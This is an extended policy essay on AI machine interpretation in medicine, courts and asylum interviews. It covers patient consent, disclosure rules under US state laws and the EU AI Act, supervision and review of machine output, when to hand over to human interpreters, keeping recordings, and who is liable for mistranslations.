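Lopez Vera writes that most commercial translation systems send what people say to outside servers, and that patients who don't know this can't give informed consent. She warns that companies could store the data without permission, or use it for marketing or to train software. A leak could expose a whole community to stigma or legal trouble. A recording of an asylum applicant may contain the names of relatives still in the country the applicant fled.

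People may also think a machine is more private than it is. One patient in the Boston surgical study liked the AI because it felt as if nobody else was listening. But Haynes reports that Lexi, a start-up that sells AI medical interpreting, transcribes every conversation and keeps logs, and that a team including clinicians and certified interpreters carries out regular audits. The audits are good for accuracy, but a patient who chose the machine so that no one from her community would hear about her pregnancy would want to know about them first.

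Institutions should ask separately for permission to keep a recording in the person's file and to let the vendor train its software on it. If one signature covers both, people have to give up their voice data to be understood. A recording on file can help the person prove a mistranslation later, so an applicant who refuses to have it kept should understand that they may be giving up their best evidence. Interpreting today's appointment doesn't require training the software on the recording, so refusing that use should not disadvantage the person.

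### Whether a yes is free

How freely people can refuse machine interpretation depends on the alternative. A patient can easily refuse if a telephone interpreter is available within a minute, but has a strong reason to accept even very bad software if they would otherwise wait three hours in pain. A defendant in jail who refuses could spend another week there while the court looks for an interpreter. Agreeing shows that the defendant prefers the machine to a longer stay in jail, but not that they think it is good enough.

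An adult defendant who understands the risk of machine interpretation may reasonably accept it for a short scheduling hearing, so the court shouldn't automatically ignore that choice. Refusing would take away the better of two bad options. The defendant's agreement can justify using the machine that day, but it can't prove that the court met its duty to provide an interpreter.

Consent is a much weaker justification when other people depend on the interpretation. A witness who is happy with the machine can't decide for the jury that its version is accurate. A defendant can't sensibly agree to use a machine for a guilty plea if they also rely on it to learn which rights they are giving up. An asylum applicant may not know which details mattered until the refusal letter arrives.

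Applicants may also worry that refusing machine interpretation will look uncooperative to the official who is judging their honesty. Someone other than that official should ask whether they accept it, ideally before the day of the interview, and the notice should state that refusing won't affect the decision. Institutions should record how long a wait they offered, and shouldn't count a postponement as a missed appointment or a delay caused by the person. People also need to be able to change their minds. Someone who agrees to the machine should keep their place in the queue for a human interpreter, because they may realize after ten minutes that the machine can't follow their accent.

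### Telling the people who rely on the words

A doctor who uses machine interpretation knows it was used, but a colleague who reads the notes a month later may not. Court and asylum records may pass through even more hands. A judge on appeal may compare two interviews without knowing that software interpreted one of them, and the applicant's lawyer can't challenge a machine's wording without knowing that a machine was used. In the British appeal over the ChatGPT-translated letter, the judge learned only by chance that ChatGPT had translated it.

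Translators have tried to solve a similar problem with labels. According to MasterWord, the 2023 edition of a standard from ASTM International recommended "bilingually reviewed translation" for text that a qualified translator had checked and "unedited machine translation" for text that nobody had checked. In October 2024, after much discussion among the people who use the labels, ASTM International's *Revision of F2575-23e2 Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2024) proposed changing them to "Professionally Verified Translation" and "Un-Verified Translation."

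The proposed labels are easier to understand, but the second no longer mentions a machine. A judge would learn that nobody had checked the text, but not whether a program or a person had produced it. Both facts matter for testimony, because people and software make different mistakes.

The labels are for written work. The current edition of ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025) excludes interpreting and refers readers to a separate standard. A hospital or court could still use similar labels on its records of interpreted conversations. Each label should give the product and version, the date, the language setting and the location of the original audio. It should also state whether a reviewer listened to that audio or only read the transcript.

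### What US states require

California's AB 3030 (California Legislature, *Health care services*, 2024) comes closest to a disclosure rule for machine interpreting. It covers clinics that use generative AI to "generate written or verbal patient communications" about a patient's health, but exempts scheduling and billing. For audio, the clinic has to give a spoken disclaimer at the start and end of the interaction and explain how to reach a human. The second disclaimer is a good idea for interpreting because a patient might want a person to go over the instructions at the end of a visit.

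The act never mentions translation, but it probably covers the machine's version of the doctor's words, at least when the software is generative. The machine chooses the Spanish words and produces the voice, and the final text of the act is broader than an earlier draft by the California Legislature. That draft covered tools that "generate responses" for clinicians, which sounds more like software for answering patients' messages. A clinic could still argue that a translation only carries over what the doctor said. A legal commentary on LexBlog takes "synthetic" content, the key term in the act's definition of generative AI, to mean output that a system has created anew.

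Even then, the act is poorly suited to interpreting. It doesn't specify the language of the disclaimer, though a disclaimer the patient can't understand would hardly give clear instructions for reaching a human. A clinic can skip the disclaimer if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the communication, but the act doesn't require that professional to know the patient's language. The act covers only what the clinic tells the patient, so it doesn't require anyone to warn the doctor that a machine interpreted the patient's answers.

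Other states have chosen different triggers. Texas has S.B. 1188, described by the American Medical Association, and a broader act, described by the law firm Akerman, that has been in force since January 1, 2026. A Rhode Island law signed in June requires disclosure of AI use (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use*, 2026). Colorado has a new AI law, summarized in Colorado Hospital Association's *AI in Health Care* (2026), and the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) has considered a bill on AI in dealings with patients.

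| Law or bill | What triggers it | Would a machine interpreter? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. 1188 | AI recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Probably not, because it only passes on the doctor's |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | A provider uses AI in health services or treatment | Probably |
| Rhode Island law | AI documents the visit | Only if the product also drafts the notes |
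| Colorado SB 26-189 | An organization uses automated decision-making technology | Unclear, because the doctor still makes the decision |
| Hawaii bill | A provider uses AI in interactions with patients | Probably, if it becomes law |

The Hawaii bill has the most useful definition, which covers any AI-generated content about a patient that someone uses as a basis for an important decision. A machine's English translation of "my chest felt tight" would easily qualify. Most of the other laws depend on the AI's purpose, so they can miss a system that supplies the facts for decisions but doesn't make them.

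### The gap in the EU's transparency duty

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission says this is meant to help people decide how far to trust what they hear. But its guidelines list "automated translation or transcription tools" among the systems the duty does not cover. They also exclude cases in which staff use AI to help them communicate with someone.

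That makes sense for a translate button on a website, but it is harder to defend for a voice that speaks to a patient for 20 minutes, possibly imitating the doctor's intonation. The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive. A machine that only relays other people's words arguably doesn't respond to anyone, but one that asks "Do you mean tired or short of breath?" does. A vendor could therefore bring its product under the duty by adding the clarifying questions human interpreters ask, while a cruder product stayed outside it.

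Other parts of the act help a little. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice, though not on translated text. Since December 2, 2026, this duty has applied to systems already on the market, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A patient wouldn't hear the mark. However, the guidelines may exempt live, unrecorded output if marking isn't technically feasible and people know the content is AI-generated, so a vendor that wanted the exemption would have to tell them.

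The act also requires organizations to inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This could cover asylum interviews, but not before December 2027, and only if live interpreting counts as high-risk. Police may have to disclose even less, because the interaction duty exempts systems that the law authorizes for investigating crimes, including ones that investigators use to communicate with possible suspects. Separate rules on informing people in criminal proceedings still apply.

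### Whether warnings do more harm than good

A patient warned about serious mistakes may refuse the machine and rely on a teenage son, who could well do worse. This would be a strong objection to warnings if patients were already suspicious of machine interpreting, but they seem more inclined to trust it. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review in which patients often found even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worried about errors.

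*Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* reports that the caregivers and clinicians interviewed had misgivings about AI but were open to using it. Caregivers imagined using it for quick questions, or on evenings and weekends, when they thought interpreters were harder to get. One Russian-speaking caregiver would use it to talk to the nurses.

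These people were giving their views on AI in general. No published study seems to have compared patients or asylum applicants who received a notice with others who didn't. The nearest evidence is from Attanasio and colleagues' experiment, where English speakers became only a little more critical of the translations after learning how well readers had understood them. They had nothing at stake, so a patient in pain might react differently. A hospital could test this by giving patients one of two notices at random, then recording how many asked for an interpreter, how long they waited and whether they understood their instructions.

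Comparing the machine with the alternatives can also make the notice less likely to scare people. A warning that the machine makes mistakes is alarming on its own, but a patient can make a better decision if they also hear that a trained interpreter could be on the telephone in ten minutes, and that relatives who interpret often leave things out.

A more serious worry is that a warning mainly protects whoever gives it. After an injury, the hospital or vendor can argue that the patient knew the machine made mistakes and used it anyway. Recent legislation does little to prevent this. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that states kept passing disclosure rules, but none of the many bills on liability for harm from AI tools had passed so far that year.

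But withholding the warning wouldn't make anyone more accountable, and the patient would lose the chance to refuse. Hospitals should give the warning without asking patients to accept the risk of errors, because patients can't check the translation. The notice should name the office responsible for mistakes and explain how to complain in the patient's own language. The hospital chose the product and can test it, so it should still have to answer for the errors it warned about.

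## Who supervises the machine and when a human takes over

A hospital that is held responsible for a machine's mistakes has good reason to look for them. It can test the machine before using it, have a human interpreter listen to conversations as they happen, keep an interpreter on call, review recordings and collect reports of errors. Courts and asylum authorities have the same options.

| Method | When it finds errors | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost or staffing |
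|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before use and after each update | Weak languages and dialects, recurring errors | Rare errors, anything absent from the test material | Bilingual testers for every language |
| Interpreter listening live | Within seconds | Fluent mistranslations, such as a lost "not" | Errors in other conversations they are also watching | About the price of ordinary interpreting |
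| Interpreter on call | After someone asks for help | Problems that people in the room notice | Errors that sound plausible | Payment for the minutes used |
| Sampled review of recordings | Days or weeks later | Patterns of errors, rules that staff ignore | Most individual errors | About six weeks of one interpreter's time a year |
| Incident reports | After someone discovers a mistake | Harm, strange errors | Errors that nobody discovers | Little, but people must be able to report in their own language |

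The estimate for sampled review assumes 9,382 interpreted appointments a year, the number at St James's in Dublin, and a half-hour check of one appointment in 20.

### Testing by language and setting

Good average scores can hide dangerous mistakes, as the AirPods' Mandarin scores did. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes a stricter test for AI systems that talk to patients. Clinicians decide before the test which failures are critical, and a good average can't make up for a critical failure. In Hussein's hypothetical example, a system that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery does well on average but misses a warning sign, which could be enough to keep it out of use. Hussein describes the framework as an untested proposal.

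A hospital's list of critical failures in machine interpreting might include reversed negations, wrong doses and the wrong side of the body. An asylum authority would add changes to names, dates, family relationships and who did what to whom.

Passing such a test means little without enough material. If a machine makes no critical error in $n$ independent passages, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

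$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 14 passages, the number Feinberg and colleagues used for each language, the limit is 19 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300. A hospital that wanted that assurance for ten languages in both directions would need 6,000 passages, so it would make sense for hospitals to share test recordings and results. The recordings would also need to include many different speakers, because a machine that misinterprets someone once will probably do so again.

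Which product works better can depend on the language. Chao and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese. Hospitals should therefore approve a product for particular languages and uses, and retest it on the same recordings whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Listening live or waiting for a call

Singh and colleagues estimate that LingualAI costs 3 to 4 cents to run for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a telephone or video interpreter. They propose that certified interpreters supervise the app live, correcting or overriding it when necessary. Their study did not test this arrangement.

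An interpreter who supervises a single conversation costs about as much as one who interprets it, so a hospital saves little by having them supervise instead. If one interpreter supervised four conversations at once, the cost would fall to about $1.70 to $2.70 for each, but they could listen to each only a quarter of the time. The software would have to show them where to listen, and it is still bad at detecting its own errors. People who monitor automated systems also tend to lose track of what is going on, which makes it harder to take over.

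Keeping an interpreter on call is cheaper. If one conversation in ten needed an interpreter for ten minutes, the average extra cost would be about $0.70 to $1.10 per conversation. But the interpreter can't hear the conversation until someone calls, and people won't call about errors they haven't noticed.

Software can also help a human interpreter. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026) describes Intercall, which shows interpreters a live transcript and translation so that they don't miss names, numbers and technical terms. More than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use it. The interpreter has heard the original and can ignore a bad suggestion, although reading a screen while listening could be distracting. This seems a safer use of the technology, but it doesn't help when there is no interpreter.

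### Reviewing recordings and reports

A random sample would mostly contain the most common languages. If a hospital had 20 conversations a year in Khmu, a 5 percent sample would include about one of them, so the hospital should review all 20.

Reviewers also need to distinguish dangerous errors from clumsy wording. According to Haynes, Jaide Health has translators label each correction to a written translation as style, clarity or critical meaning. Reviewers of recordings could use the same categories and report the critical errors separately for each language.

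Incident reports can help find similar errors. If a patient reports that the machine translated *fatiga* as "tired" when she meant short of breath, the hospital can search its other Spanish recordings for the same word and contact anyone whose care the mistake might have affected. The reports can't provide an error rate, because a month without reports may only mean that nobody noticed the errors.

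### Why a supervisor needs both languages

If a court clerk's log reads "I have so much money", a supervisor who speaks only English cannot tell whether the person said that or the opposite, as a Punjabi speaker did in California. Experience and attention don't help, because the English is the same in both cases.

A supervisor who speaks only one of the languages can check whether staff offered an interpreter, how long people waited, and whether staff called an interpreter before discussing consent. These checks are useful but don't show whether the interpretation is accurate. A rule requiring a "human in the loop" should therefore specify that this person speaks both languages, including the relevant dialect, and can hear the original speech.

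### When a human should take over

Singh and colleagues would bring in an interpreter for high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms and low-confidence machine translations, and whenever anyone asks for one. Spulak wants courts to give staff criteria for recognizing when a simple exchange has become complex. Both proposals are sensible, but the signs that an interpreter is needed should depend as little as possible on the machine's translation.

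| Reason to switch | Sign that doesn't depend on the translation | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| The person refuses the machine | They point to the picture of an interpreter or push the phone away | Call an interpreter without asking for a reason |
| Repeated misunderstanding | Two attempts to explain the same point have failed | Stop rephrasing and call |
| Unsupported language or dialect | It is not on the institution's list of tested languages, or the person doesn't recognize a recorded greeting | Call before starting |
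| Distress | The person cries, falls silent or seems frightened | Pause, offer privacy and call |
| Consent or legal rights | Staff are about to present a form, a choice of treatment or a question about rights | Call before raising the subject |

The last reason is probably the easiest to act on, because the doctor or judge usually knows what is coming. Distress is harder to judge, since a quiet patient may be frightened or just tired. Heldenberg (2026) writes in *Human Escalation* that patients' preference is the most common reason for switching to a human in practice, but he gives no figures. He runs No Barrier, which sells AI interpreting.

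Users of LanguageLine's automated interpreter can ask for a human interpreter by pressing 0 or saying a phrase such as "I need a live interpreter." Pressing 0 is the better option for someone whose speech the software keeps misunderstanding, provided that someone has explained it to them.

### The longest acceptable wait

Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 123 health care leaders about routine, lower-risk conversations. One in five would use AI immediately, and about three in four would consider it after waiting five minutes for an interpreter. Boostlingo sells AI interpreting and acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. The answers show how long managers are willing to wait, which may have little to do with how long a patient can safely wait.

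Equiti (2026), which provides human interpreters by video and telephone, puts its average connection time at under 20 seconds. This average probably depends mostly on common languages. *Medical Interpreting Where AI Makes Sense. Where it doesn't* (Heldenberg, 2026) gives an example of a clinic that can reach a Spanish interpreter by telephone in under a minute and a Mandarin one in two, but needs 12 to 15 minutes for Haitian Creole. If this clinic used the machine whenever the wait exceeded five minutes, it would always use it for Haitian Creole, which probably has less training data, and never for Spanish or Mandarin, where software tends to do well.

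The limit should instead depend on what the wait could cost the person. No trial seems to have established safe limits, but these would be reasonable to start with:

| Situation | Longest wait before using a machine |
|---|---|
| Medical emergency | None, but staff call an interpreter at the same time |
| Routine conversation in a tested language | Five minutes |
| Setting a court date for someone in jail | The end of the same day |
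| Non-urgent consent, a guilty plea or an asylum interview | No limit, because staff should postpone instead |

### When nobody can find an interpreter

In an emergency, the doctor should use the machine for short questions whose answers the patient can also show, such as where it hurts or which tablets they took. If a bilingual relative is there, the doctor can ask important questions through both the relative and the machine, and treat any disagreement as a warning. The doctor should record any answer that remains doubtful as unknown in the notes. For example, a doctor who is unsure about an allergy can choose a drug that avoids the risk. Staff should keep trying to reach an interpreter, who then goes over everything with the patient.

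If the usual telephone service fails outside an emergency, staff may still be able to try another supplier or use two interpreters in a relay. For a speaker of a Mayan language, for instance, one interpreter translates into Spanish and another from Spanish into English. A relay is slow and adds a step where errors can occur, but both interpreters can ask questions. If neither option works, the institution should postpone the conversation, book an interpreter before the person leaves, and keep the person's place in the queue.

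### Three cases

The patient in Heldenberg's example speaks Haitian Creole and has waited three weeks for a 20-minute consultation before surgery, so the clinic has had time to book an interpreter. If it forgot, the receptionist should call one as soon as the patient arrives. Meanwhile, a nurse can measure the patient's blood pressure and use the machine for simple instructions if the clinic has tested it in Haitian Creole.

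If an interpreter joins after 13 minutes, the surgeon has only seven left to explain the operation. The surgeon should extend the appointment or arrange a call for the next day, since a rushed explanation could leave the patient unable to decide. If no interpreter joins, the surgeon can still examine the patient but should postpone the consent discussion.

Suppose a Punjabi-speaking defendant in jail agrees to let a machine interpret a short hearing to set his next court date. The only date available is after the legal deadline for his trial, so the prosecutor asks whether he will give up his right to a speedy trial. The judge should stop the hearing before the machine translates the question, and the clerk should call a telephone interpreter. The interpreter first checks what the defendant has understood so far, then interprets the question and his private conversation with his lawyer. If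 the court can't reach an interpreter that day, the judge should find a date within the deadline and not treat the defendant as having given up any rights.

**An asylum interview.** The Arabic word *bab* can mean "door" or "gate." Shehadeh reports a case in which "gate" was the wrong choice and the mistake prolonged the proceedings. Suppose an authority lets a machine interpret, against the rule suggested above, and it makes the same mistake:

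1. The applicant says that soldiers broke the *bab* of his apartment.
2. The machine translates this as "They broke the gate."
3. The official asks what the gate looked like, and the machine uses *bawwaba*, which means only a gate.
4. The applicant answers truthfully that there was no gate.

His answers now contradict each other in the English translation. When this happens, the official should stop and call an interpreter. The interview should then start again from the beginning, because the machine may have mistranslated other questions too. The official shouldn't use differences between the two interviews against the applicant unless an interpreter has checked them against the recording.

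### Products that combine machines and interpreters

In October 2026 Equiti bought Lexi, a start-up whose staff audit its AI interpreting. *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Lexi's AI covers more than 35 languages and dialects, while Equiti's human service, Martti, covers more than 250. Equiti plans to use AI for approved lower-risk conversations and human interpreters for complex decisions or whenever a patient asks. If a routine check of vital signs uncovers something serious, the clinician can switch to a human interpreter without ending the session.

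This arrangement spares the hospital a second supplier for the fallback, and Martti's interpreters have 120 hours of training, above the 100-hour level at which Flores and colleagues found far fewer errors. But the clinician still has to notice that something serious has come up. If Equiti really connects people to interpreters in 20 seconds, avoiding a wait is a weak reason to start with the machine in most cases. The main remaining reason is price, and a company that sells both services may have a higher profit margin on one of them.

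Companies describe the switch from machine to human interpreter differently. LanguageLine says its switch is seamless, and its system can also bring in an interpreter automatically. Heldenberg wrote in December 2026 that on most platforms someone has to trigger the switch by hand, and that the AI session then ends, the interpreter receives none of its history, and the patient may have to repeat everything.

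Repeating everything is tiring, but it can be safer than giving the interpreter an AI summary, which may contain the mistake that made the switch necessary. A better design would give the interpreter the original recording and a transcript in the patient's language, then leave time to confirm the important answers.

There is very little evidence on how well handovers work. In Geneva, staff called an interpreter in 2 of the 15 consultations that a researcher watched, but this doesn't show whether they switched every time they should have. GLOBO, another interpreting company, reports that its AI interpreter did particularly well in administrative settings in a 2025 pilot, though it also offers the product to clinicians.

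A proper trial would measure the time from the request for a human interpreter to the interpreter's first words, the share of calls that fail, and the number of machine errors that the interpreter corrects. Bilingual reviewers would also listen to conversations that only the machine interpreted and count how many should have been handed to a human. The Monash trial that Lagonsin describes could collect all of this.

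### Keeping the audio in both languages

In the asylum case, the English record contains a contradiction and nothing to explain it. A recording of the applicant's answer would show that the applicant said *bab*, but a reviewer would also need to hear the machine's question to know that it had asked about a *bawwaba*. A transcript isn't enough, because the speech recognizer may have misheard the words. An institution that wants people to be able to contest errors therefore has to keep audio of everything said in both languages, with the times at which each person spoke.

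Human interpreting needs the same record. Shehadeh reports that recordings from UK asylum cases, when they exist, often show that the interpreting was inaccurate. He also wants the record to identify the interpreter and their qualifications.

Recordings pose a serious privacy risk, because other parties may obtain them and people can recognize a voice even after the name is removed. LanguageLine's (2026) terms for UK public bodies allow it to disclose communications without liability when the law compels it to.

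Some products avoid this by keeping data on the device. Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* states that once a user has downloaded the languages, the iPhone does all the processing and keeps the conversation data. That is good for privacy, but the hospital has nothing to review unless it makes its own recording.

Institutions should keep a recording for as long as someone might need it. A hospital could delete a routine conversation after a few months unless someone complains, and keep a consent discussion for as long as the patient can bring a claim. Courts and asylum authorities should keep recordings until every appeal is over. The applicant's lawyer should receive a copy, and the authority should log everyone who listens to the original. If a patient doesn't want to be recorded, staff can still use a machine to give directions. Testimony and asylum interviews need to be recorded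 whether a person or a machine interprets.

### Reopening a decision

Suppose nobody noticed the problem with *bab*, and the authority refused the claim partly because of the contradiction. The applicant's lawyer should be able to ask for a review, which could work like this:

1. The authority gives the lawyer the full recording and the machine's output.
2. An independent interpreter who hasn't read the refusal translates the disputed passages again, including the questions.
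3. Someone other than the original official checks whether the decision relied on anything the machine got wrong.
4. If it did, the authority withdraws the refusal and interviews the applicant again with a human interpreter.

The applicant shouldn't have to prove that the claim would otherwise have succeeded, because a wrong answer may also have changed the questions that followed. If the authority has lost the recording, it shouldn't be able to rely on the disputed answer. The Kansas court took a similar approach when the government couldn't show what the driver had read on the screen.

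Applicants could miss the deadline for this procedure. An applicant who reads no English may learn about the error only after a lawyer has found someone to listen to the recording. The time limit should therefore start when the applicant receives the recording, with extra time if nobody can translate it quickly.

In court, a defendant could use the same kind of evidence to request a new trial or permission to withdraw a plea. A hospital can act without waiting for a complaint. It should contact the patient, correct the notes and every copy it has sent out, and repeat the consent discussion if the operation hasn't taken place.

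Spulak recommends that courts set up a grievance procedure for machine translation. Courts should explain how to complain, who decides, what evidence they consider and what redress is available. People should keep their right to sue or appeal whether or not they use the procedure, because a complaints office may be able to apologize for an error but not overturn a conviction.

### Who is liable

A vendor, an institution and a professional can all contribute to the same injury. The vendor may have advertised a language that its product handles badly, the hospital may have bought the product without testing it, and the doctor may have used it when a human interpreter was available. The law on who is liable is unsettled and differs between countries. Heldenberg writes that the provider and the institution remain liable, not the AI vendor, but his company is a vendor and would benefit from that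 rule.

Contracts can move much of the cost to the customer. Several of these examples come from companies that provide human interpreters, but AI vendors can use similar terms:

- Google's terms for its Interpreter Mode forbid using devices where they are likely to pick up protected health information, such as in medical facilities. A clinic that ignored this would have a weak claim against Google.
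- Day Interpreting makes customers "solely responsible" for what they decide on the basis of an interpreted call.
- Under Jeenie's *Terms of Use*, someone who continues past a warning that the interpreter may not meet every health privacy rule agrees to hold the company and the interpreter harmless.

A patient who never agreed to the vendor's contract can generally still sue the hospital, but the contract determines how much the hospital can recover from the vendor. If a court awards a patient $1 million and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $60,000, the hospital or its insurer has to pay the other $940,000.

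Even a vendor that accepts full liability may be unable to pay. According to figures Haynes collected in early 2026, Opalite had raised $700,000, Lexi $1.4 million and No Barrier $3 million, so hospitals should ask for proof of insurance as well as a promise to pay. The contract should also list the approved languages and uses, require notice before the model changes, and give the hospital access to recordings and error reports.

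Professionals' liability should depend on what they could control. A doctor who ignored an available interpreter is more at fault than one who followed hospital policy and received a fluent mistranslation. An interpreter who has to monitor four conversations at once shouldn't be responsible for an error in one they couldn't hear, because their main role would then be to take the blame.

### The rule each view would choose

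People who want only qualified humans to interpret would let software assist an interpreter but never replace one. Under their approach, institutions would record interpreted testimony and check human interpreters too. If no qualified interpreter was available, a court or asylum authority would postpone the hearing or interview. The strictest supporters would refuse a machine even for a short hearing, which could leave a defendant in jail longer.

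Those who prefer machine interpretation to none would let staff use it after a genuine search for a human interpreter had failed, or immediately in an emergency. Staff would have to record whom they called and how long they waited, and switch to a human interpreter as soon as one joined. Managers would have to review those records, because a hospital that fails to find an interpreter every night needs a better interpreting contract.

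A risk-based rule would allow a machine only in languages and situations that the institution had tested, and an interpreter would have to be available before anyone asked an open question. The rule would also require triggers for switching to the interpreter and regular review of recordings by people who speak both languages. It permits the most everyday use, so it needs the most supervision. A clinic that can't afford the testing or review would have to call an interpreter instead.
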